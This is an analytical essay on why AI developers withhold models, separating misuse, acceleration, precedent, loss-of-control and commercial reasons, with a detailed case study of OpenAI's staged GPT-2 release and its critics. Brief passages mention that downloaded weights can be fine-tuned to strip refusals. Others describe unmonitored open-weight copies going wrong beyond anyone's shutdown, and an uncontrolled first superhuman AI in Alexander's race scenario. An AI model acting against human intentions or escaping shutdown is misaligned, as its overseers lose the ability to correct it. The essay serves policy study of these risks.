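# Misuse and Acceleration as Reasons for Withholding AI: How Public Debates over Openness Confuse Them

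## What are the misuse and acceleration reasons for withholding AI?

For most of the history of artificial intelligence, researchers published nearly everything, and many still regard that as part of doing science. Since 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, people inside and outside the field have argued over whether some models and findings should stay private. Those who want something withheld usually give one of two reasons. The misuse reason is that someone may deliberately use it to do harm. The acceleration reason is that releasing it would speed up progress in AI capabilities, leaving less time to make them safe.

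Evidence against the misuse claim may not weaken the acceleration claim, or vice versa. A model may be useless to criminals but still show a rival laboratory how to build a better one, and researchers may learn nothing from a model that is very useful for fraud. Much of the confusion starts because people tend to use the word "dangerous" for both risks.

### What a developer can release

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes what a typical research project produces. The researchers train a model with some change to the usual method, measure how well it does, and write a paper. They also have the code that ran the experiment, which they see much like a biologist's lab notebook. And they have the model itself, which consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. By custom they put all of this online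 so that others can check it and build on it.

Each item saves the recipient a different part of the job. Someone who has only the paper must still write the software, find the data and pay for the computing. Having the code saves them from writing the software, and having the training data as well lets them rebuild the model from scratch. Having the weights saves them from training the model, which is the expensive part. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open releases leave out the data or the full code, so they prefer "open-weight" to "open-source". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public.

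Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five differences between open-weight and closed models. More people have access to an open-weight model, they can customise it more freely, and they can run it on their own machines. The developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are released and, by default, cannot see what anyone does with them.

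Access through a company's servers is more limited. The developer keeps the weights, users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Some knowledge still gets out, because a rival can train its own model on the answers (called distillation).

Who gains most from a release depends on what is released. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A strong scientific idea helps highly skilled groups that had not quite reached it. Code helps less skilled groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who could not afford the training. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about attackers and defenders and explicitly considered only misuse,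 but their reasoning also applies to competing developers. A fraudster can do little with a paper and a great deal with weights, while a leading laboratory whose own model is better than the released one may have much more use for the paper.

### From release to deliberate harm

The misuse argument for withholding AI applies when a developer would release something that a person with harmful intent could get hold of. The release must also add to what that person can do, or make it easier, and the attempt must get past whatever defences exist. If any of these conditions isn't met, the argument fails in that case.

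Most of the dispute is about how much ability a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues frame this as marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with existing tools and models. If a web search gives a poisoner the same help, the release has added little, even if the model's answers look alarming. In early 2024 they reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that past studies had mostly not measured marginal risk. Far more capable models have come out since, so the 2024 findings shouldn't be assumed to hold for them, but marginal risk is still the right thing to ask about.

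Publication also helps defenders, sometimes more than it helps attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give computer security as a favourable case, because once researchers disclose a software flaw, programmers can often fix it within weeks and send the fix out automatically. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software update will stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

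A common objection to withholding research is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard this and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This seems right for a community that can act together, but it is less persuasive for a single laboratory that cannot make the others do the same.

### From release to less time

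Acceleration can be a reason to withhold AI even if everyone involved means well. When a developer releases something, other developers learn from it or build on it, and capable systems arrive earlier or in more places. People working on safety then have less time before the systems they worry about exist.

For that reason the argument fits badly into the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed a third category, structure, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. People who think in terms of misuse try to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while those who think in terms of accidents want a more careful or more competent engineer. The structural view is for cases where changing one person's behaviour would do little to reduce the danger, because the pressure comes from the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of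 a fatal crash in 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. The crash looks like an accident, but market pressure contributed a good deal to it.

The acceleration reason is structural in this sense, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not draw that conclusion. They mention review before publication only as an answer to misuse.

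A release can accelerate AI in two ways, and it can do one without the other. Frontier speed-up is absolute acceleration, meaning that the world's most capable systems arrive earlier. Catch-up is relative acceleration, in which a developer or country that is behind narrows the gap, whether or not the frontier moves faster. Suppose a leading developer is going to build a dangerous system in January, and its nearest rival will build one a year later. A release that brings both dates forward by six months is pure frontier speed-up. If it brings only the rival's date forward, to April of the first year, it is pure catch-up, because the first such system still arrives in January.

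Catch-up may still be the worse of the two. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He accepted that openness could speed up AI and so leave less time to solve what he called the control problem, which is how to get advanced AI to do what its designers intend. He added that safety researchers already share most of their work, so more openness would mainly help everyone else. But he expected a marginal increase in openness to have at most a modest effect on speed. He was also unsure of the direction, since a rule forcing every developer to be open might make invention less profitable and so reduce investment.

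Bostrom put much more weight on how close the race is. If a finished system needs another six months of work before anyone can control it, a developer with a year's lead can stop to do that work and still be ahead. A developer with a three-month lead would lose first place, possibly to someone who may be less careful. A close race creates the same pressure against any safety measure that makes the system slower or weaker. But Bostrom also saw a benefit in openness, because outsiders can examine the system and notice dangers its builders have talked themselves out of seeing. He thought openness about safety techniques in particular was clearly good, provided it did not give away too much else.

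Bostrom's paper needs some care when applied to present disputes, because by openness he mostly meant code, algorithms and scientific ideas. It hardly discusses released weights, which are central to the later argument. He also thought faster AI progress was probably good in the near and medium term, and in the long term too for anyone who prioritises people now alive. So a critic can accept his whole causal account and still welcome the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists faster research and cheaper development among the benefits of open weights. Someone persuaded by the acceleration reason would count some of the same effects as drawbacks.

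Observers can measure a gap between developers more easily than they can tell whether the frontier has moved early. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. That figure doesn't measure how much of the followers' progress came from other developers' releases, which is harder to determine.

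### Reasons that resemble these two

At least three other reasons for withholding turn up in the same arguments.

The precedent reason for withholding a fairly harmless model is to make caution normal by the time a dangerous one exists. Its defenders can grant that the current model will hurt nobody, so showing that it is harmless does not refute them. A stronger objection would be evidence that early restraint fails to carry over to later models, or that false alarms make the public lose patience. Bostrom noted that openness today may also set a precedent, by becoming a norm or leading to promises that developers cannot easily break, and so make them more likely to give away more advanced systems as well.

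Loss of control means an AI system acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop. The argument against releasing weights is that many people will run copies nobody monitors, and one of those copies may go wrong where nobody can shut it down. This risk differs from misuse and acceleration because it doesn't require a user to intend harm or a developer to move faster. The term can also be confused with a developer's loss of control over who uses its model and for what, which Tse and colleagues classify as misuse. They leave loss of control in the stronger sense out of their list of risks because no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears. That is defensible in a framework for developers, but it is less reassuring because the evidence would have to come from copies nobody monitors.

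The simplest reason is commercial advantage. A company keeps a method secret because competitors would copy it. To outsiders, this can look the same as withholding to prevent catch-up, since rivals don't learn the method in either case. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, observe that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They attribute leading developers' growing secrecy to both competition and fear of misuse. Self-interest can also favour openness. Bostrom mentions that it helps with recruitment, because researchers like to publish and build a reputation.

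### Five questions that separate the reasons

Asking what would satisfy someone is the quickest way to find out which reason they are giving. In the table, "safeguards" means measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or make it unable to fulfil them.

| Question | Misuse | Frontier speed-up | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stay back? | Whatever works as a tool for an attacker, chiefly weights | Ideas and results that the leading developers lack | Anything that saves a trailing developer work or money: methods, code, weights |
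| From whom? | People who intend harm | Developers at the front, well-meaning ones included | Developers or countries behind the front |
| Do safeguards help? | Yes, as far as they survive tampering | No | Hardly: a polite model is just as useful to build on |
| Does an equal model elsewhere make withholding pointless? | Largely, if attackers can get that model | Largely, if the leaders already know how to make it | Only if the trailing developers can get it or learn from it |
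| What evidence would count? | Attackers succeeding with the model where they failed without it | Leading systems arriving earlier than they otherwise would have | Followers closing the gap because of the release |

The same questions help identify the other reasons for withholding AI. Someone arguing from precedent has no particular recipient in mind. Someone worried about loss of control wants to keep the weights from honest but careless users as much as from criminals, and cares about safeguards on the system's own conduct. A company protecting its business wants to shut out competitors but is willing to sell access to everyone else.

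Suppose, as a first example, that a company uses ordinary methods to train a model that is good at phishing, which means writing messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. The model is nowhere near the frontier, but it writes fluent, personal messages in forty languages. To prevent misuse, the company would withhold the weights, since a paper describing ordinary methods gives a fraudster nothing to use. Safeguards would help while the model runs only on the company's own servers, but a fraudster who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that removing harmful topics from the training data prevents misuse more robustly, but phishing messages read like ordinary polite correspondence, so it is hard to see what one would remove. Withholding the weights achieves little if fraudsters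 can already download an equally good model, so the useful evidence is a comparison of what they manage with and without this one, with email filters running as usual. As for acceleration, the leading developers learn nothing from this model, though a small company might save some money by building on it.

Pilz and colleagues model performance as p = A(H(i)), where i is the money spent on training, H converts money into computing operations, and A converts operations into performance. When a paper shows how to train models more cheaply, the better method raises A, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. This distinction follows Tucker and colleagues (2020), who drew it for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*.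 Better methods and better chips together cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Frontier speed-up is the performance effect as it applies to the richest developers. The access effect does not always lead to catch-up, because the leaders can also use a published method and may keep their lead. More people can do what only the leaders could do a year earlier, but the leaders have advanced further by then. The gap narrows if the leaders have reached a point beyond which better performance is of little use, or if they were already using the method in secret, since publication then helps only their rivals.

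The five questions have different answers for this paper than for the phishing model. The idea itself would have to be withheld, because competent developers could write their own code, so withholding only the code would delay them only briefly. The relevant readers are all developers, including conscientious ones. Safeguards don't apply, because a paper has no behaviour to restrain. It matters who already knows the method, which the existence of an equal model elsewhere doesn't establish by itself. The evidence would be the dates and costs of later models rather than criminal use. The paper also raises an indirect misuse concern, since cheaper training eventually gives more people, some of them malicious, access to dangerous capabilities. Anyone who wants the paper withheld for that reason should say so, because better defences in the meantime may address that concern but wouldn't address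 a concern about speed.

### Three kinds of confusion

Someone who says "This is too dangerous to release" might mean any of the reasons above, or several at once. Holding several reasons isn't dishonest, but if the speaker doesn't separate them, listeners cannot tell what evidence would change the speaker's mind. When one reason fails, the speaker can also switch to another without anyone pointing it out.

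A critic can rebut the wrong reason for withholding AI. Suppose a researcher objects to publishing a training method because it will intensify the race between AI developers, and a critic answers that the resulting model writes phishing messages no better than an amateur could. That may be true, but it doesn't address the researcher's concern about acceleration. The reverse mistake is to tell someone worried about fraud next month that nobody can stop technological progress.

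A remedy can also address the wrong reason. A laboratory worried about acceleration might keep its model's weights private but publish its full method, which would keep fraudsters from using the model but still help competitors build their own. Staged release, which means publishing successively larger versions of a model over time while watching for harm, is designed to address misuse. The delay may slow imitators somewhat, but watching for harm doesn't help against acceleration, because reports of misuse don't show whether competitors are developing AI faster.

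People can also talk past each other when they are discussing the same reason. Kapoor and colleagues think this explains much of the heated disagreement about misuse. One study examines whether a model gives dangerous answers, another examines whether defences already exist, and each side treats the part it looks at as the whole question.

A critic has rebutted the wrong reason if the original statement would still stand even if everything in the reply were true. When the speaker gave several reasons, a reply that defeats one of them deserves credit for that part. This test compares what people said with what others answered, so it doesn't require guessing what anyone secretly feared. A company with money at stake can still make a sound argument, and the suggestion that a speaker who talked about misuse was "really" worried about acceleration needs its own evidence, such as a statement by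 that speaker. The test can end a dispute by showing that the two sides were answering different claims, or narrow it to a real disagreement, such as whether fraudsters could already get an equally good model.

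## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and what did its critics rebut?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason.

GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given a few opening lines, it could continue them, sometimes for a page or more. OpenAI's main example was a generated news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which included an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. On subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit, OpenAI got a reasonable passage about half the time. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under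 water. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights.

### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI listed four ways people might misuse a model like GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. Each requires someone who intends harm. OpenAI also mentioned biased language, which can do harm without anyone intending it, but gave no example.

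OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger versions of GPT-2, the dataset and the training code. It published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a small version with 117 million parameters. It also explained that it had chosen web pages for the dataset by following links that Reddit users had posted and other users had voted up. A student who later tried to copy the model told Shevlane that the published code was "basically 80% of what you need". A competent laboratory that wanted its own GPT-2 mainly needed more computing power.

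By the five questions in the previous section, OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits a concern about misuse much better than one about acceleration. OpenAI withheld the part a spammer could use. When it later shared the larger versions privately, it chose partners who would study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text, and forbade them to pass the model on. It treated the existence of similar models elsewhere as a reason to release more. It collected evidence about harmful use and did not try to measure whether rivals were moving faster. Its decision to withhold the dataset and training code is less clear-cut, since this delays honest developers as much as dishonest ones.

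Someone trying to slow the field would also have kept quiet about the result. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, observed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the hard part of technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved at all. GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier OpenAI model, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. OpenAI announced in its post that this had worked and that it expected further gains from more computing power and data. That may have been the most useful information in the post for a competitor.

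### Did OpenAI also give an acceleration reason?

Two passages in the announcement could suggest that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to avoid accelerating AI progress. In the first, OpenAI wrote that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so basic to the field that nobody could control research of this kind "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". But the acceleration reason includes the claim that slower progress would be safer, and OpenAI did not make that claim. The remark ends a paragraph on fake images, audio and text, just after a call for better countermeasures. In that context, the slowdown looks like a drawback of controlling such research, which if anything is a reason to hesitate. Shevlane reads the remark as a lament. A reader who wants slower AI progress may take it as a hint that OpenAI does too, but someone who thought a slowdown would be a disaster could also have written it.

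The second passage quotes the OpenAI Charter, the 2018 statement of principles in which the company predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Those words could cover either misuse or acceleration. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI worries that a late race towards very advanced AI would leave too little time for safety precautions, so its staff knew the acceleration argument, but they did not use it here. They introduced the quotation straight after describing deceptive and abusive text, then compared AI with biotechnology and computer security, fields that have long debated whether to publish work with "clear misuse potential".

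OpenAI also said that its strategy would give the AI community more time for discussion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. This aim is easy to confuse with the acceleration reason because both concern time. OpenAI wanted more time between GPT-2's creation and its spread, while the acceleration reason concerns the time before more capable systems exist. A laboratory can delay a model's spread without affecting when more capable systems arrive.

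### What OpenAI's staff said afterwards

Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, including OpenAI staff, and gave them pseudonyms. One senior member of OpenAI, given the name Cameron, recalled that in 2018 staff told people they had "deep fakes for text" and asked whether that was worrying. Some of those people advised against releasing it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posted it to colleagues, who grew more alarmed.

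Cameron's two reasons for withholding GPT-2 were potential misuse and "a symbolic thing". As Cameron put it, "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" A second employee, Robin, also spoke of symbolism. Cameron expected progress to keep getting faster, and thought that if the field did not start changing its publication habits while doing so would "seem like a big joke", it would not be ready when those habits mattered. This is the precedent reason. Cameron took faster progress for granted and did not suggest that withholding GPT-2 would slow anyone down.

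Google also influenced the decision. In January 2019 its researchers published a post about a related system, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that competitors would soon discuss text generation without mentioning the dangers, and that OpenAI should "try and frame this" first. This motive was competitive in a sense, but it was a reason to speak early, whereas a company trying to stop Google from catching up would have had reason to say less.

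Evidence from before GPT-2 supports the misuse reason. OpenAI staff co-wrote a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, published a year before GPT-2, which asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing or abstain from it for security reasons. This earlier evidence matters because people tend to describe their motives more favourably in retrospect, and OpenAI's staff had an interest in looking principled. Private competitive motives do sometimes emerge. In an October 2022 email quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured releasing a model partly because it would make new rivals harder to fund. Neither Cameron nor Robin told Shevlane of a motive like that.

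### Too weak to be dangerous

Academics reacted largely negatively, by Howard's account. One common complaint was that GPT-2 was nothing special. Shevlane quotes a tweet in which a researcher pointed out that the model beat the previous best perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles by only 0.8 points, and added, "So it's dangerous now." Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 17.48 on that test, against an earlier 18.3. But on LAMBADA, which requires the model to keep track of a long passage, it scored 8.6, compared with a previous record of 99 and about 1 or 2 for people.

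Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the fullest case that the model was harmless in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. Zhang found the unicorn story incoherent, since the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and thought the nonsensical prompt made such slips easy to miss. Zhang concluded that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. A correction at the end of the essay weakens this conclusion, because Zhang had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples and the right ones were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories".

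Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Zelikman argued that much misuse doesn't need coherent text, since fake news mostly has to repeat its headline's claim. Zelikman worried more about astroturfing, which means faking popular support by posting under many identities. Someone had done this in the American dispute over net neutrality, and the fake comments could be spotted because nearly all of them followed the same format. A model that writes endless short, varied comments would remove that clue.

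Later research supported Zelikman on the quality of the text. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported a Cornell University study in which readers took GPT-2's articles for genuine news nearly as often as they did *New York Times* articles. But propagandists could already hire writers, and the study didn't compare the cost or effect of the two methods, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 gave them something they lacked.

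Zhang also argued that publicity is the best defence against a technology that works by deception. In Zhang's view, Photoshop did little lasting damage because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. Zelikman answered that people mostly use photographs to support what they say in words, so distrust of all online text would do far more harm. Websites might have to verify every user's identity, or people might retreat into small circles they already trust. This was a disagreement about misuse, and about whether society could adapt to it easily. The two writers were closer on the release than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous technology of this kind, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was that dangerous.

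### Easily replicated

A New York University professor told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. Howard estimated that this would cost roughly $50,000, and perhaps twice as much after trial and error. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 had ten times the parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors, or ten rented servers at about $5,300 each for the month. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy the hardware for about $20,000.

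Howard took these figures to mean that withholding GPT-2 had one good effect and one bad one. It gave everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, much as a security researcher warns people about a software flaw before publishing the details. But the attacker he feared most was a foreign government trying to swing an election, which could easily find $100,000, while small organisations that might build defences could not. Howard is often counted among OpenAI's critics, but he presented this as the side of the argument that no one had yet stated carefully. He wrote of whether OpenAI should release the model, "Frankly, I don't know."

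OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that others could reproduce its results. It claimed only that holding back the model would reduce how many could do so at first and gain some time. The objection about replication therefore applies only to a claim of lasting prevention, which OpenAI never made. The disagreement was about how much time this would gain and what anyone would do with it. Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could download something comparable to the full model.

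### Publicity

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, mocked the "puffy press release" in an essay reproduced on Zeus News, and wrote that the world had "promptly lost its mind" over a language model. Shevlane quotes a more precise objection from an unnamed researcher's blog post. The researcher argued that withholding the model achieves something only if OpenAI's technology differs from everyone else's, and that the paper looked like mainstream work. This argument bears on misuse because, if it is right, keeping one laboratory's model private would make little difference.

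Anima Anandkumar, then at the California Institute of Technology and the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping the model and obstructing efforts to reproduce it. Others complained that reporters had tried GPT-2 before scientists could. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI had followed the ordinary practice of briefing selected journalists in advance on condition that they not publish before a set time, which led to a burst of stories on the same day about an AI too dangerous to release.

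It was reasonable to suspect that OpenAI wanted attention, since it was moving away from being a non-profit in 2019 and needed investors. Shevlane adds that a laboratory can hardly warn people about a new capability without also claiming credit for it, and academics already resented the credit that industrial laboratories received. But even if OpenAI wanted attention, the model might still have been useful to propagandists. The charge is a stronger objection to withholding the model to set a precedent, because a symbolic act needs an audience and a false alarm may make people less willing to listen next time.

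### Bad for science

Zhang argued that withholding GPT-2 was "detrimental to future progress in AI". Researchers could work quickly because they did not have to rebuild each other's work, and they could check surprising results for themselves. Zhang did address the speed of AI progress, but assumed that faster was better. Someone worried about acceleration would have seen the same speed as a reason to withhold the model. OpenAI had not given that reason, so Zhang cannot be blamed for not answering it.

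Other researchers said that secrecy was bad for safety. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington led the team behind Grover, a similar model trained to write fake news so that it could also learn to detect it. Zellers told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because defenders would then have nothing to study. OpenAI had offered the team only a restricted demonstration of a smaller GPT-2, in which they could not change how the model picked its words. The default method left a statistical trace that made the text easy to detect, and a real adversary would have changed that method. So the team built its own model and published the training code in May 2019. It held back the largest version until September, except from researchers who asked for it by email.

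This is an objection to OpenAI's remedy for misuse. It was right about access but overstated how well detection would work. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* put the accuracy of existing detectors in the low to mid-90s per cent. Even at 95 per cent, a filter misjudges one post in twenty, and a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

The table sorts the four objections by what they do to each reason for withholding.

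| Objection | Misuse | Acceleration | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to be dangerous | Defeats it, if true | Leaves it standing, since rivals can learn from a harmless model | Leaves it standing, since it assumes a fairly harmless model |
| Easily replicated | Reduces it to a matter of months | Weakens it where rivals already know the method | Shows that restraint is hard to enforce, but not that it is a bad habit |
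| Publicity | Leaves it standing | Leaves it standing | Weakens it if false alarms use up trust |
| Bad for science | Weakens it where defenders need the model | Accepts that withholding slows research and calls this a cost | Adds a cost if the habit spreads |

In 2019, therefore, people mostly talked past each other because some were arguing about misuse and others about precedent. Critics showed that GPT-2 was weak or easy to copy, but those who wanted to practise for a later, more dangerous model had already allowed for that. Zelikman called GPT-2 a "toy example" and thought the field should first have the argument over something of low consequence. OpenAI shares the blame for the confusion, because it called its decision an experiment and a case study but gave danger as its main reason, which reporters repeated.

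### The student who changed his mind

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-2 encouraged at least one person to replicate it. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it unless someone talked him out of it. Google had given him free computing time, worth about $43,000 by his estimate. He told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and that its warnings had made the project more attractive because "it was much cooler to do something scary."

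Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and two of GPT-2's builders spoke to Leahy within a day. Clark explained OpenAI's concern about misuse in more detail than its announcement had, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy became somewhat more worried but still planned to publish.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make highly advanced AI safe. Shlegeris said he didn't expect the release to do much direct harm. He cared more about whether AI researchers would be used to caution by the time someone built a truly dangerous system, and whether laboratories would feel free to take their time. Leahy reversed his position at once. He did not want to be the famous first case of someone breaking the norm of caution, and complained to Shevlane that the existing rule was "publish everything or we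 will make fun of you".

The argument about misuse had not persuaded Leahy, but the argument about precedent did, even though Shlegeris had largely conceded the point about misuse. The argument about precedent was also the closest the GPT-2 debate came to a concern about speed. Shlegeris feared that competition would push laboratories to release systems before making them safe. His concern was about haste in general, and he did not argue that Leahy's copy would teach anyone to build better AI.

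Leahy's copy turned out to be poor. In *Addendum*, a note on its performance, he admitted to several beginner's mistakes in his first tests and gave corrected scores. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was 109.47, against 8.63 for OpenAI's model, and on two other tests it was between two and six times as high as OpenAI's. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as the 117-million-parameter version that anyone could already download. Leahy thought the result made no difference to his decision, which is consistent, since Shlegeris's argument had never depended on the model's strength. Leahy also thought someone might save computing time by starting from his weights, so publishing them could still have helped to produce a stronger model.

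### Nine months of releases

OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May 2019, three months after the announcement.

| Date | Version released | What OpenAI reported about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 117 million parameters | Four possible misuses, no actual cases |
| May 2019 | 345 million | No cases. It judged the risk higher than for the first version but substantially lower than for the full model |
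| August 2019 | 774 million | No attempts at malicious use found |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Fears of machine-written disinformation on public platforms had not yet come true |

OpenAI later revised its parameter counts, so the first two versions are also listed at 124 million and 355 million parameters. The third was originally listed at 762 million.

Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI reviewed the release process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which they published in August and revised in November. OpenAI had also given four outside groups access to the larger versions to study how easily people fall for disinformation, how extremists might use the model, bias in its output, and how to detect text it generated.

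The absence of known misuse is only weak evidence that the full model was safe to release. OpenAI could not see how people used the copies they had downloaded, and a government running a propaganda campaign would try to hide it. For most of the period, OpenAI was also watching how people used smaller versions, which wrote less convincing text. Cameron told Shevlane that a colleague had warned in April 2019 that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions.

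Meanwhile, others were publishing models of similar size. Two days after OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but had not got access. Their model performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests but better than the 774-million-parameter version. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing time from Google, most of it wasted on experiments. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. Google had a commercial reason to help, because programs written for its chips bring customers to its cloud service. In September, the software company Salesforce released a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was easier to steer towards a chosen subject or style.

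By then little remained of the misuse reason for holding back the last version, and Cameron acknowledged that the other models had influenced the decision to release it. OpenAI still waited until November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release* it publicly gave the precedent reason, explaining that it had kept to its plan, even though larger models were already out, to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". Clark had said much the same to MIT Technology Review in August, arguing that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if it had none, somebody would have to create them.

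Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's example influenced other companies. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, said in May 2019 that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought the danger of fake news was overstated, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Google and Microsoft each withheld the weights of a large language model in early 2020. It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from conviction. Cameron attributed some of it to fear of bad publicity, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers at the largest companies. The restraint also proved fragile. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI planned in 2022 to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before releasing the weights, but someone leaked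 them after 12 days.

In August 2019, Nvidia announced Megatron, a language model more than five times the size of GPT-2. It kept the weights private, a decision Cameron attributed to public relations, but published the code for training such a model across many processors at once. Gokaslan thought a high-school student could train one with this code and enough money. The new habit of withholding weights addressed concerns about spam but not about the pace of AI, which would have been a reason to withhold the code.

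Clark, by then at the AI developer Anthropic, returned to the decision five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him as saying that harms forecast by people who understand the technology well will happen at some point, but that "we have a poor record" of working out when, on what scale and how severely. Clark saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. Willison notes that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

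Clark's concession is about misuse, mostly its timing, and doesn't settle whether the rehearsal was worthwhile. He had also become warier of giving governments power over AI, because they rarely give it back. But he still supported the 2019 announcement's request that governments track AI's effects on society and the growth of its capabilities. This was the announcement's only proposal that would have produced evidence about the speed of AI progress as well as its harms.

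## Who has openly withheld AI work to avoid speeding up the field?

Nobody at OpenAI said in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 would usefully slow AI down. Other people had been making that kind of argument for years, and OpenAI was their first big target. When Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, they promised to make everything it developed freely available. Within a week the blogger Scott Alexander objected in an essay that is still one of the clearest statements of the acceleration reason.

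### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether a "Dr. Evil" could use their work. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs together would stop the occasional bad actor. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Alexander argued that this focus on misuse was the wrong worry, because if anyone, even a villain, could control the first superhuman AI, humanity would be luckier than it could reasonably expect.

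Alexander asked readers to imagine a race between two people. Dr. Good will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral doesn't think about safety and wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, creating a lead long enough to allow for testing. But if Dr. Good publishes everything along the way, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on, so the most careless person in the world decides when that happens.

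In this story, publication causes both kinds of acceleration. Dr. Amoral catches up, and since Dr. Good was deliberately waiting, the first superhuman system also arrives sooner. The disaster at the end is loss of control, which nobody intends.

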